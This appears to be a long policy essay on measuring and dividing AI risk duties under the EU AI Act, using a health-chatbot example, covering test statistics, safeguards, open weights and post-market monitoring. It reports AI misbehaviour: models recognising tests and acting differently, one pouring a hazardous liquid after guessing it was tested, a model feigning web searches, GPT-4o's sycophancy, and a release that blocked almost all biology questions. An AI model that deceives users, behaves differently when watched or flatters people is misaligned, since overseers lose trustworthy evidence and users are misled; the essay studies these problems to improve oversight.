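Checking the model's answers narrows the range slightly more than a study with people does and is much easier, so a provider should start there. After that, more checking gains very little, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about what people do. Only a study with people can reduce that uncertainty, and the British trial showed that the provider can't safely guess the result from the model's performance alone.

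The middle estimate is about 900 harmful events, but the chatbot's marginal risk depends on how many would have happened without it. If the same five million people had used web searches instead, the chatbot adds 100 events if searches would have led to 800, and prevents 300 if they would have led to 1,200. A test of the chatbot does not measure how many events searches would have led to.

No one can measure the inputs this way for rare disasters, so risk modellers have to rely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected less than a fivefold increase because laboratory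 skill is only one of the obstacles to an attack.

A provider could use such a forecast to connect a test result with a probability of harm, the weakest step in most assessments. However, the forecast applies only if the effect is well above 2.62, the top of the trial's pooled range. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers, which makes the estimates easier to use but doesn't show that they are correct.

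### What clean tests leave open

Suppose a provider runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion similar chats would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't show which is right. To be equally confident of no more than 100 failures in a billion chats, the provider would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

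Small medical tests leave much more uncertainty about failure rates. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o answered all 28 trials correctly in one of four triage categories. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still extended down to 87.7%, so it might get one such case in eight wrong. The five random samples that providers send to the AI Office can help its staff understand a test, but they are too few to establish a failure rate.

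The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand variations on the same 50 questions provide much less information than 10,000 different questions. And if an attacker searches for the few inputs that cause a failure, the average failure rate hardly matters. Providers therefore need both large random samples and experts who search for failures.

### Do tests predict real use?

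OpenAI has a large advantage in assessing harms before release because it can compare its forecasts with what ChatGPT later does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

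Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of the time whether the content would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was more accurate for most of the problems whose rates changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. An error that large would be wider than the whole range for dangerous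 answers in the medicine example. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can reduce.

Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. A regulator could therefore make rough checks on several providers without seeing anyone's private conversations. Both versions would miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including it, but a billion real conversations would include about a hundred such failures.

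Another weakness of ordinary tests is that models can often recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of conversations and tasks, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real conversations and to a similar share of simulated ones. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, made the traditional tests recognisable.

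*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models from several companies could tell tests from real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and at each company that keeps its models closed, the newest model scored higher than the older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same ability in 37 open models.

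Recognising a test matters for safety only if the model then behaves differently. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found some evidence that this happens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This does not prove that suspicion made the model more careful, because a very obvious danger might both look like a test and be easier to avoid. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and went ahead despite the hazard.

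Even so, a provider can't assume that behaviour in recognisable tests will carry over to real use, and if it doesn't, the 3/*n* rule can't be relied on. Li and colleagues recommend publishing, next to each safety result, how easily models recognise the test. This would take little effort and give regulators a reason to trust some clean results less than others. Where possible, providers should also estimate everyday failures from realistic conversations and reserve artificial tests for dangers too rare or too serious to wait for.

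### Who decides what is acceptable?

However accurately harms are measured, someone must still judge whether 900 harmful events are too many for a chatbot that also gives millions of people useful advice about their medicines. Under the Code, the provider makes that judgment. It must justify its criteria and, as CSET emphasises, set them before it assesses the model, which makes them harder to relax when a release date approaches. The provider can still revise them between models if it records the change and the reasons.

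Less visible choices, such as how to score refusals, can matter as much as the criteria. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which has learned to refuse dangerous requests. When it refused during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes 30 of 100 break-in tasks, fails at 30 and refuses the other 40, counting refusals as successes gives a score of 70%, counting them as failures gives 30%, and leaving them out gives 50%. A risk tier that starts at 60% would include the model only under the first method.

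OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but another provider could choose differently, and the two scores would look comparable when they were not. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that every provider has to explain its choice at each one. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from October 2026, also finds that providers' biological tests are difficult to compare. It recommends that they use a standard format to report the help a model gives, and that they specify in advance what they will do when a model crosses each threshold.

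These proposals would make providers' decisions easier to criticise, but providers would still make them. That is hard to defend for the most serious risks, because a provider receives the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. The risks from separate decisions also add up. If ten providers each accept a 1% yearly chance that their model will contribute to a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, society faces a yearly chance of almost 10%, which no provider chose and none could reduce much alone.

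Aviation regulators expect any one kind of catastrophic system failure in large airliners to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They can set this limit partly because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. The EU's AI Office has no comparable data, so a precise limit on the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic would rest largely on forecasts. Officials also know less about the models than providers do, and any fixed test score they set could be out of date within months.

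These are good reasons to let providers design the tests and capability tiers, but not to let them decide how much danger the public should accept. The AI Office, or preferably the EU's legislators, could set a ceiling, even a rough one, on the added risk from each kind of severe harm and require providers to show that their tiers keep the risk below it. For less severe harms, such as bad advice about medicines, comparing the chatbot with the alternatives would be more sensible than setting a fixed maximum.

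Regulators would then need people within the company who could check a provider's reasoning. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office has already held on outside evaluators' qualifications and independence. In November 2026, the Commission's *Call for participants* announced another workshop, for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluators, who would work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They might see unreleased models, training data and incident records. Participants will discuss how long the evaluators should stay, who should grade them, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact what they publish.

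## Who can reduce the risks, and with which safeguards?

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks her clinic's chatbot what to take for a sore back. If it suggests ibuprofen and she takes it, the combination of drugs could cause dangerous bleeding. A developer trained the language model behind the chatbot, a cloud company hosts the model, a software firm built the chatbot, and the clinic offers it to patients. These four organisations know different things about the woman and can change different parts of the product.

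| Actor | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results and patterns across many customers | The model and the filters around it |
| Host | Customer accounts, traffic and attempted break-ins | Who has access, and how well protected the model is |
| Application builder | The chatbot's instructions and test conversations | What the chatbot asks, which sources it uses and which topics it avoids |
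| Clinic | Medical records, staff and local services | Which patients use the chatbot and when a nurse takes over |
| Patient | Her symptoms and the tablets in her cupboard | What she tells the chatbot and whether she follows its advice |

### Changing the model

The developer can act first, by removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted relearning the missing knowledge during further training on 300 million tokens of text on those threats. The models could still use the information when it was included in the prompt, so filtering probably protects less well when a model can search the web.

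Filtering suits knowledge that few people need. It would not help the woman on warfarin, because her chatbot needs information about dangerous drug combinations. The developer can instead train how the model responds. Clinicians write or grade sample replies, and training makes the model more likely to reply as they prefer, for example by asking which medicines someone takes before recommending another. OpenAI drew on clinicians in this way for the 2025 update that improved ChatGPT's replies to distressed users.

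A new model can also behave worse than the old one. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models. The company dealt with this largely by changing its own app's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Firms that connect their software to the models through an API write their own system prompts. A clinic's patients would therefore benefit only if the firm that built their chatbot knew about the problem and wrote similar instructions.

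Someone at the developer has to notice such problems and have the authority to delay a release. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing how the company manages it, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The people given these responsibilities must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates the roles to good practice in other safety-critical industries. Separating them matters most when the manager who wants to release a model on time would otherwise also decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

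### Screening requests and replies

Developers can also screen what goes into a model and what comes out. The usual tool is a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags dangerous requests or replies. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested such classifiers on 10,000 prompts designed to get around a model's training. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

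Because dangerous requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can interrupt far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. Suppose a health chatbot has ten million conversations a month, and in 100 of them the user wants help with a biological weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 95 dangerous conversations and interrupt about 100,000 harmless ones. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave about 15,000, or roughly 160 for every dangerous conversation the classifier stops.

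Anthropic accepted far more false alarms than that when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at first because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A day after the release, The News International published an explanation of the refusals, *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fewer than 5% of sessions on average triggered any safeguard. The share would have been much higher in a health chatbot, where most questions involve biology.

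In August a more precise classifier reduced the biology interruptions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Patients could now get help understanding symptoms or lab results, and doctors could get help with more of their clinical work. Anthropic estimates that waiting for this classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. However, the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from leniency.

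A false alarm also does less harm if the user still gets an answer. When a classifier flags a biology question, Fable passes it to Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model. A parent whose toddler has swallowed washing-up liquid would probably get good advice from either model. A scientist working on a new drug loses more, because Anthropic still sends professional questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

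Comparing a model's scores under different safeguards gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce its performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that version 5.1 completed 55.8% of the tasks in a coding benchmark with the public safeguards and 60.9% with the more permissive ones. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6% and 75.3%, respectively, on a set of scientific research tasks. That gap is smaller than the sampling error Anthropic reported for earlier models on the same benchmark. Neither benchmark measures how well a model answers patients.

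Screening also affects privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable for 30 days to look for misuse, so it would hold the health questions of a clinic's patients for that long. The company is introducing a system in which business customers store the conversations themselves. Automated checks would still run, but the customer's own staff would normally do any human review. This would be better for confidentiality, but the clinic would need someone who can recognise misuse.

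### One model, two levels of access

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

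Both versions have the same capabilities, so an attack with either could be equally severe, but vetting lowers the probability of one. A known vaccine laboratory is much less likely to plan an attack than an anonymous customer, and it has much more use for a model that answers questions about viruses. The laboratory would lose that help if Anthropic applied the public safeguards to everyone, and an attacker could get it too if Anthropic applied the permissive ones to everyone.

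Anthropic also released the model in stages. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for models of this class and let only a handful of organisations use them. Defenders used the restricted model to secure important software before the company released a public version less than three months later. Supporters of resilience want this kind of head start, although three months gives a hospital little time to replace its computers.

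Safeguards can differ by task as well as by customer. Starting with version 5.1, Fable could search for software flaws, which defenders need to do, but requests to exploit those flaws still went to a weaker model. This change and better classifiers together reduced interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's coding tool by about 60% per session.

Vetted access gives the developer considerable power over who can defend themselves against cyberattacks. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only selected US organisations could use it. A European hospital that wanted to test its own network had to use weaker tools, although it faced the same attackers. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Other governments have a reasonable interest in the criteria for access, since these affect whether their hospitals can use the model.

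### The application and the clinic

The cloud company that hosts the model can protect it from theft, check who its customers are and suspend suspicious accounts. These measures work against criminals, but they don't protect the woman on warfarin from a health chatbot's bad advice. The host may not know what the chatbot's account is used for, and suspending it would also cut patients off from good advice.

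The software firm that builds the chatbot knows its users are patients, so it can have the chatbot ask about medicines before it mentions a painkiller, check each suggestion against a database of drug interactions, and send anyone with chest pain to the emergency number. In the British trial described earlier, people often left out important symptoms, so questions like these could prevent mistakes that a more knowledgeable model would still make. The firm also decides what happens when a classifier flags a message. Firms that use Fable 5.2 through the API have to set up the transfer to another model themselves. If they don't, a patient with a harmless question about a virus may get no answer.

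Only the clinic has the woman's medical record. If it lets the chatbot read her list of medicines, the chatbot can take the warfarin into account even when she forgets to mention it. The clinic can also limit the chatbot to simple matters, or have a nurse review the replies.

Reviewing every reply would be expensive. If a group of clinics had 2,000 replies a day to review and each took two minutes, it would need about 67 hours of nursing time daily, or eight or nine full-time nurses. Reviewing only the 5% that software marked as risky would take a little over three hours. But if 12 of the 2,000 replies were dangerous and the software marked nine of them, the other three would reach patients unreviewed, even if the nurses caught every mistake they saw.

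Software can also check people's work. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool that used a language model to check their decisions and alert them to possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the tool, though the study found no clear difference in patient outcomes. Clinicians ignored many of the alerts at first, and Penda had to coach them to use the tool, which no developer could have done from a distance.

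The patient can protect herself only if she knows what to look out for. Warnings are easy to add, but developers now seem to use them less. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that 26% of language models' answers to medical questions carried a disclaimer in 2022, but only about 1% did in 2025. Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the AI Act's transparency rules for chatbots took effect in August 2026, even though the penalties for high-risk systems are on hold. So the patient must be told that she is talking to a machine. She would benefit more from a warning next to the word ibuprofen that people on blood thinners should not take it.

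She also needs a way to get help if the advice was wrong. If a complaint button notifies the clinic, a nurse can call her the same day, and the clinic can report the error to the builder. Compensation depends on liability law and comes much later.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

The European Commission lists what a model's provider must include in its documentation for firms that build on the model, such as the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical requirements for integration, and where the training data came from. This information is useful, but a firm could read it all and still not learn, for example, that the model tends to recommend painkillers without asking about other medicines. Whether the documentation helps someone who takes other medicines depends on how seriously the provider takes the requirement to explain the model's limitations.

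The builder's duties depend on what it intends the chatbot to do. If the chatbot only gives general health information, the builder has mainly transparency duties. If the chatbot is meant to guide diagnosis or treatment, EU law will often treat it as a medical device that needs independent assessment. The chatbot would then be high-risk, and the builder would be its provider.

According to the European Commission's Article 25 page, a clinic that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on a provider's duties, though a contract can allocate them differently. Clinics often prefer to offer a chatbot under their own name because patients trust that name, so they should check the contract before rebranding. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the lighter duties of a clinic that remains a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions,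 train its staff, make sure that people can oversee the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it poses a risk.

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

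Few firms will come near that threshold. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 15.6 trillion tokens to train, so a third of its compute corresponds to about 5.2 trillion tokens. A builder that fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of medical conversations would use 1/26,000 of that, so it would still have duties for its chatbot but none as a provider of the model.

The one-third figure measures how much work went into a change, which can differ greatly from its effect. A little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or make it much more likely to give confident medical advice. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, since the figure is only indicative, but it would first have to learn of the change. The rule is sensible for ordinary builders. If every firm that adjusted a model's tone had to document the model like a developer, many small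 firms would give up fine-tuning, including the kind that makes a chatbot safer.

If a firm's changes to a model cross the threshold, its duties depend on the original model. Normally, the firm has to document only those changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the strictest duties for it.

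When a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps the figure secret. The modifier's threshold should be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but a modifier who cannot estimate the figure would have to use 3.3 × 10^22, which is 63 times lower, because of the developer's secrecy.

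### Open-weight models

The clinic could also run its chatbot on an open-weight model. It could then keep patients' conversations on its own computers and use the version it had tested for as long as it liked, whereas customers of a hosted model depend on the developer to keep a version available. Anthropic's announcements for Fable, for example, include an apology for a period when Fable 5 was unavailable.

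Open weights also let outside researchers examine a developer's model without asking permission, as Bone and colleagues did when they traced Olmo's age bias to one stage of its training. Universities and small firms can adapt a model to a language or a disease that large developers neglect.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and the developer may not know who still uses a faulty version, such as a clinic whose copy gives dangerous advice about warfarin. People who download the model can also run it without classifiers and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Limiting downloads to vetted users stops working once one of them shares a copy. Removing dangerous information from the training data protects for longer than these safeguards, because an attacker has to train the model on the missing information.

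The ease of removing safeguards is a serious weakness when someone wants to build a weapon, but it matters much less for accidents in health advice, because the clinic and its software supplier have no reason to remove them. For a clinic, the greater danger is an old model that nobody maintains. The software supplier could reduce that danger by recording which version each customer runs and testing new versions as they appear.

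The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must let people use, modify and share the model freely, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It also loses the exemption if it collects personal data from people who download the model, unless it needs the data strictly for security. But it may verify who its users are if it doesn't discriminate unfairly.

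The exemption is based on the assumption that openness can replace documentation. That is true for a research group that knows how to test a model, but less so for a four-person firm building a health chatbot, which can download the model and still not know how well it handles questions about drug interactions. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer whose model anyone can download would negotiate an agreement with each firm that uses it.

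### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Applied to AI, this principle would give each duty to the actor that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It is a good starting point because society gets more safety for the same money.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a chatbot from a different builder, all based on one model, and each chatbot's advice about medicines harms ten people a year. The model's developer could spend €2 million on training the model to ask what people already take and prevent half of the 10,000 cases, at €400 each. Each builder could then spend €20,000 on checking replies against a database and prevent four of the five cases left at its clinic, at €5,000 each. Each clinic could then spend €15,000 on linking its medical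 records and prevent the last one.

If a case costs €10,000 in treatment and lost earnings, the first two measures are clearly worthwhile, but the third is worthwhile only if the link also prevents other mistakes. The developer can prevent harm at by far the lowest cost, but if the law gave it the whole duty, 4,000 people a year would still suffer harms that were worth preventing. The principle works better when legislators apply it to each precaution separately.

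Assigning responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost also assumes that they know about the problem. A builder can correct a model's poor replies about self-harm with a few lines of instructions, which may cost less than retraining the model, but only if it knows the replies are poor. Anthropic disclosed this weakness in its system card, so a builder who read the card could act on it. If a developer doesn't disclose a weakness, every builder has to discover it independently, possibly from a patient's complaint, and the builder is no longer the one who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

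Unequal bargaining power causes a similar problem. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, suggests that providers and their customers agree in their contracts who must comply after a modification. That can work between two large companies, but a customer that spends €30,000 a year on a model will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. Those terms may leave it with duties that the provider could perform at much lower cost. The AI Office may publish fairer model terms, but using them is voluntary.

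The Act itself strengthens the larger company's position, because a provider that rules out high-risk use of its chatbot need not help a firm that repurposes it for such use. That firm may then have to test for faults the provider has already found. Legislators could require providers to disclose known failure modes that affect safety, even for uses their terms exclude. This would take little extra work, since providers already have the test results, and the law could still protect genuine trade secrets.

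Teichmann would allocate duties by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These cover factors that a comparison of costs leaves out, such as how much each company gains from the product. They also help to explain why the patient should not carry the duty, even though reading a warning takes her almost no effort. She controls what she swallows, but she may not know that ibuprofen is dangerous for her. The principles can conflict. For example, a small clinic has a great deal of control over how patients use the chatbot but very little capability to test it.

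Harm sometimes comes from connecting products that work well separately. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses AI systems from four suppliers. One system estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it alerts staff if the patient deteriorates afterwards. The first supplier releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then become less reliable, although nobody has changed it, because its supplier tested it with the old estimates. The update would probably not count as a substantial modification, so it would not trigger a new assessment. Only the hospital can be expected to know that the two systems are connected, and it doesn't know how either works inside. The simplest precaution is for the first supplier to announce the update in advance, so that the hospital can have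 the alarm system tested with the new estimates before using them for patients.

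## What must be watched after release?

Changes around a product can leave its earlier tests out of date. General-purpose models are especially prone to this because both the models and their surroundings change so much after release. Providers therefore need post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence about a model's effects once people are using it.

### Why tests go out of date

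People find uses that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Providers also keep changing their models. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year.

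Connecting a model to new tools can make the same mistake more harmful. A chatbot that recommends the wrong painkillers gives bad advice, but one connected to a pharmacy's ordering system can also order them. Some harms are also so rare that, by the 3/*n* rule, no practical number of tests could rule them out. They appear only once millions of people use the model, so the provider has to keep looking for them after release.

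### What each method can find

The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to monitor their models after release. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the 11 methods the Code suggests, which include user feedback, bug bounties and searches of public forums. A provider that runs its own products must also monitor the model inside them, so OpenAI has to monitor ChatGPT as well as the model behind it.

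User reports cost little to collect, and they can describe what happened after a conversation ended. But the woman on warfarin will report the chatbot's advice only if she realises it was bad. If she starts bleeding a week after taking ibuprofen, she may blame the warfarin. An applicant rejected by a recruitment product never sees its output.

A provider can analyse conversations without waiting for complaints. To protect privacy, it can have a model summarise each conversation without identifying details, group similar summaries, and show analysts only the groups above a minimum size. This can reveal an unplanned use within days. However, if the minimum is 1,000 conversations, analysts won't see a group of 300 dangerous ones. The provider can also see a recommendation to take ibuprofen but not whether the patient later bleeds, and it sees nothing when a clinic runs a downloaded model on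 its own computers.

Incident databases collect cases from many providers, so they can reveal that several products fail in the same way. They rely mostly on news stories and voluntary reports, and they favour dramatic and visible harms. Searches of public posts have a similar bias. They can find misuse that people share, such as the sexualised images made with Grok, but someone who uses AI to write malicious software has no reason to post it.

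Outside researchers can look for problems that the provider has missed or would prefer not to publish. The Code requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A provider doesn't have to give this access if the model is about as safe as an earlier one. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Even with full access to the model, evaluators don't see what ordinary users ask or how they use the answers.

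Surveys and population studies can measure what happens to people, including those who never used the product, but they need to be very large. Suppose 100,000 people in a region take warfarin and 2% of them go to hospital with serious bleeding each year. Chance typically moves the total of 2,000 admissions by about 44 in either direction, so if chatbots caused 20 extra admissions, nobody could distinguish them from chance variation. In a population a hundred times larger, the same rate of harm would cause 2,000 extra admissions, about 4.5 times the typical chance variation, but researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a change in how doctors prescribe.

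Comparing people who ask chatbots about medicines with people who don't may mislead, because those who ask may be sicker. A provider can make a fairer comparison by giving an update to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Companies already run such experiments to learn which version people prefer, and could also use them to look for harm.

### The missing denominator

A count of incidents does not give the rate of harm, because

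number of reports = conversations × rate of harm × share of harms reported.

To compare how often chatbots give dangerous advice, regulators need to know how many conversations each had and what share of cases people reported. Usually only the provider knows the number of conversations, and nobody knows the share reported, which can jump after a newspaper covers a death. Suppose a database contains 40 cases of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot that had 800 million conversations and 10 from one that had 50 million. The second has four times as many reports per conversation. But if people reported 10% of the first chatbot's cases and 40% of the second's, both gave dangerous advice equally often, about once in two million conversations.

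Drug regulators have the same difficulty, since doctors and patients report only some side effects. One of their methods compares how large a share of each drug's reports involves a particular side effect. If bleeding accounts for 30 of the 200 reports about one drug and 50 of the 1,000 reports about all others, the shares are 15% and 5%. That ratio of three is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many people took each drug. The same calculation would work for chatbots, although one that is popular with patients could have a high ratio even if it answered well. When a drug's ratio is high, researchers can use prescription and hospital records to estimate how often the side effect actually occurs. They have no comparable records linking a chatbot's advice to what later happened to the person.

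Near misses can supply some of the missing information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. In the earlier example of clinics with 2,000 replies a day, nurses might stop nine dangerous replies while three others reach patients. A database of harms would contain at most three cases. If the clinics also reported the nine near misses and the number of replies the nurses reviewed, regulators could track the rate of near misses among reviewed replies over time.

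### Monitoring and privacy

The most useful record would link each person's conversations to their later health, but few people would want a company to hold it. Users tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they learn that employees may read these conversations, some will stop confiding, and a suicidal user might then miss a reply that would have directed them to a crisis line.

Deleting conversations quickly protects privacy, but a provider that deletes them after 30 days can't use them to investigate a death it learns of in the third month. The Code acknowledges that relevant information is often scattered and may be gone before a provider learns of an incident. It requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years, but this helps only if they collected the relevant information.

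Asking for consent avoids much of the conflict. Researchers could recruit 20,000 volunteers who agree to link their conversations to their medical records. The panel could show whether heavy users become lonelier. It would be nearly useless for detecting a harm that affects one user in a million, because it would have only about a 2% chance of including even one case. Volunteers may also differ from other users, especially from those with the most to hide.

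Providers could reasonably track common problems with anonymous counts, study health effects with volunteers, and use human review only for conversations that suggest severe harm. Independent auditors should check who can read those conversations, because a company allowed to search them for signs of a planned attack could also be tempted to search them for ways to sell more subscriptions.

### Reporting serious incidents

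Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the initial report.

| Harm that the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
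| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Act's own definition of a serious incident, as the law firm Latham & Watkins describes it, covers all of these except the cybersecurity breach. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a breach unless the breach also caused one of the other harms.

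The initial report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement, and what the provider has done or recommends. An analysis of the cause can follow. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file.

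The reporting period starts when a provider knows that its model was involved in an incident or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. This gives providers that don't look for incidents more time than those that do, since they learn of them later or never. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users where they can report a problem.

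Reporting deadlines work best for harms that happen on a particular day. If a model gradually makes many users more dependent on it, or slightly more willing to act on bad ideas, the provider may never find a single event serious enough to report.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, before the reporting duty applied, OpenAI released an update with gradual effects of this kind. It made GPT-4o sycophantic, or overly agreeable. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

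The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and training partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

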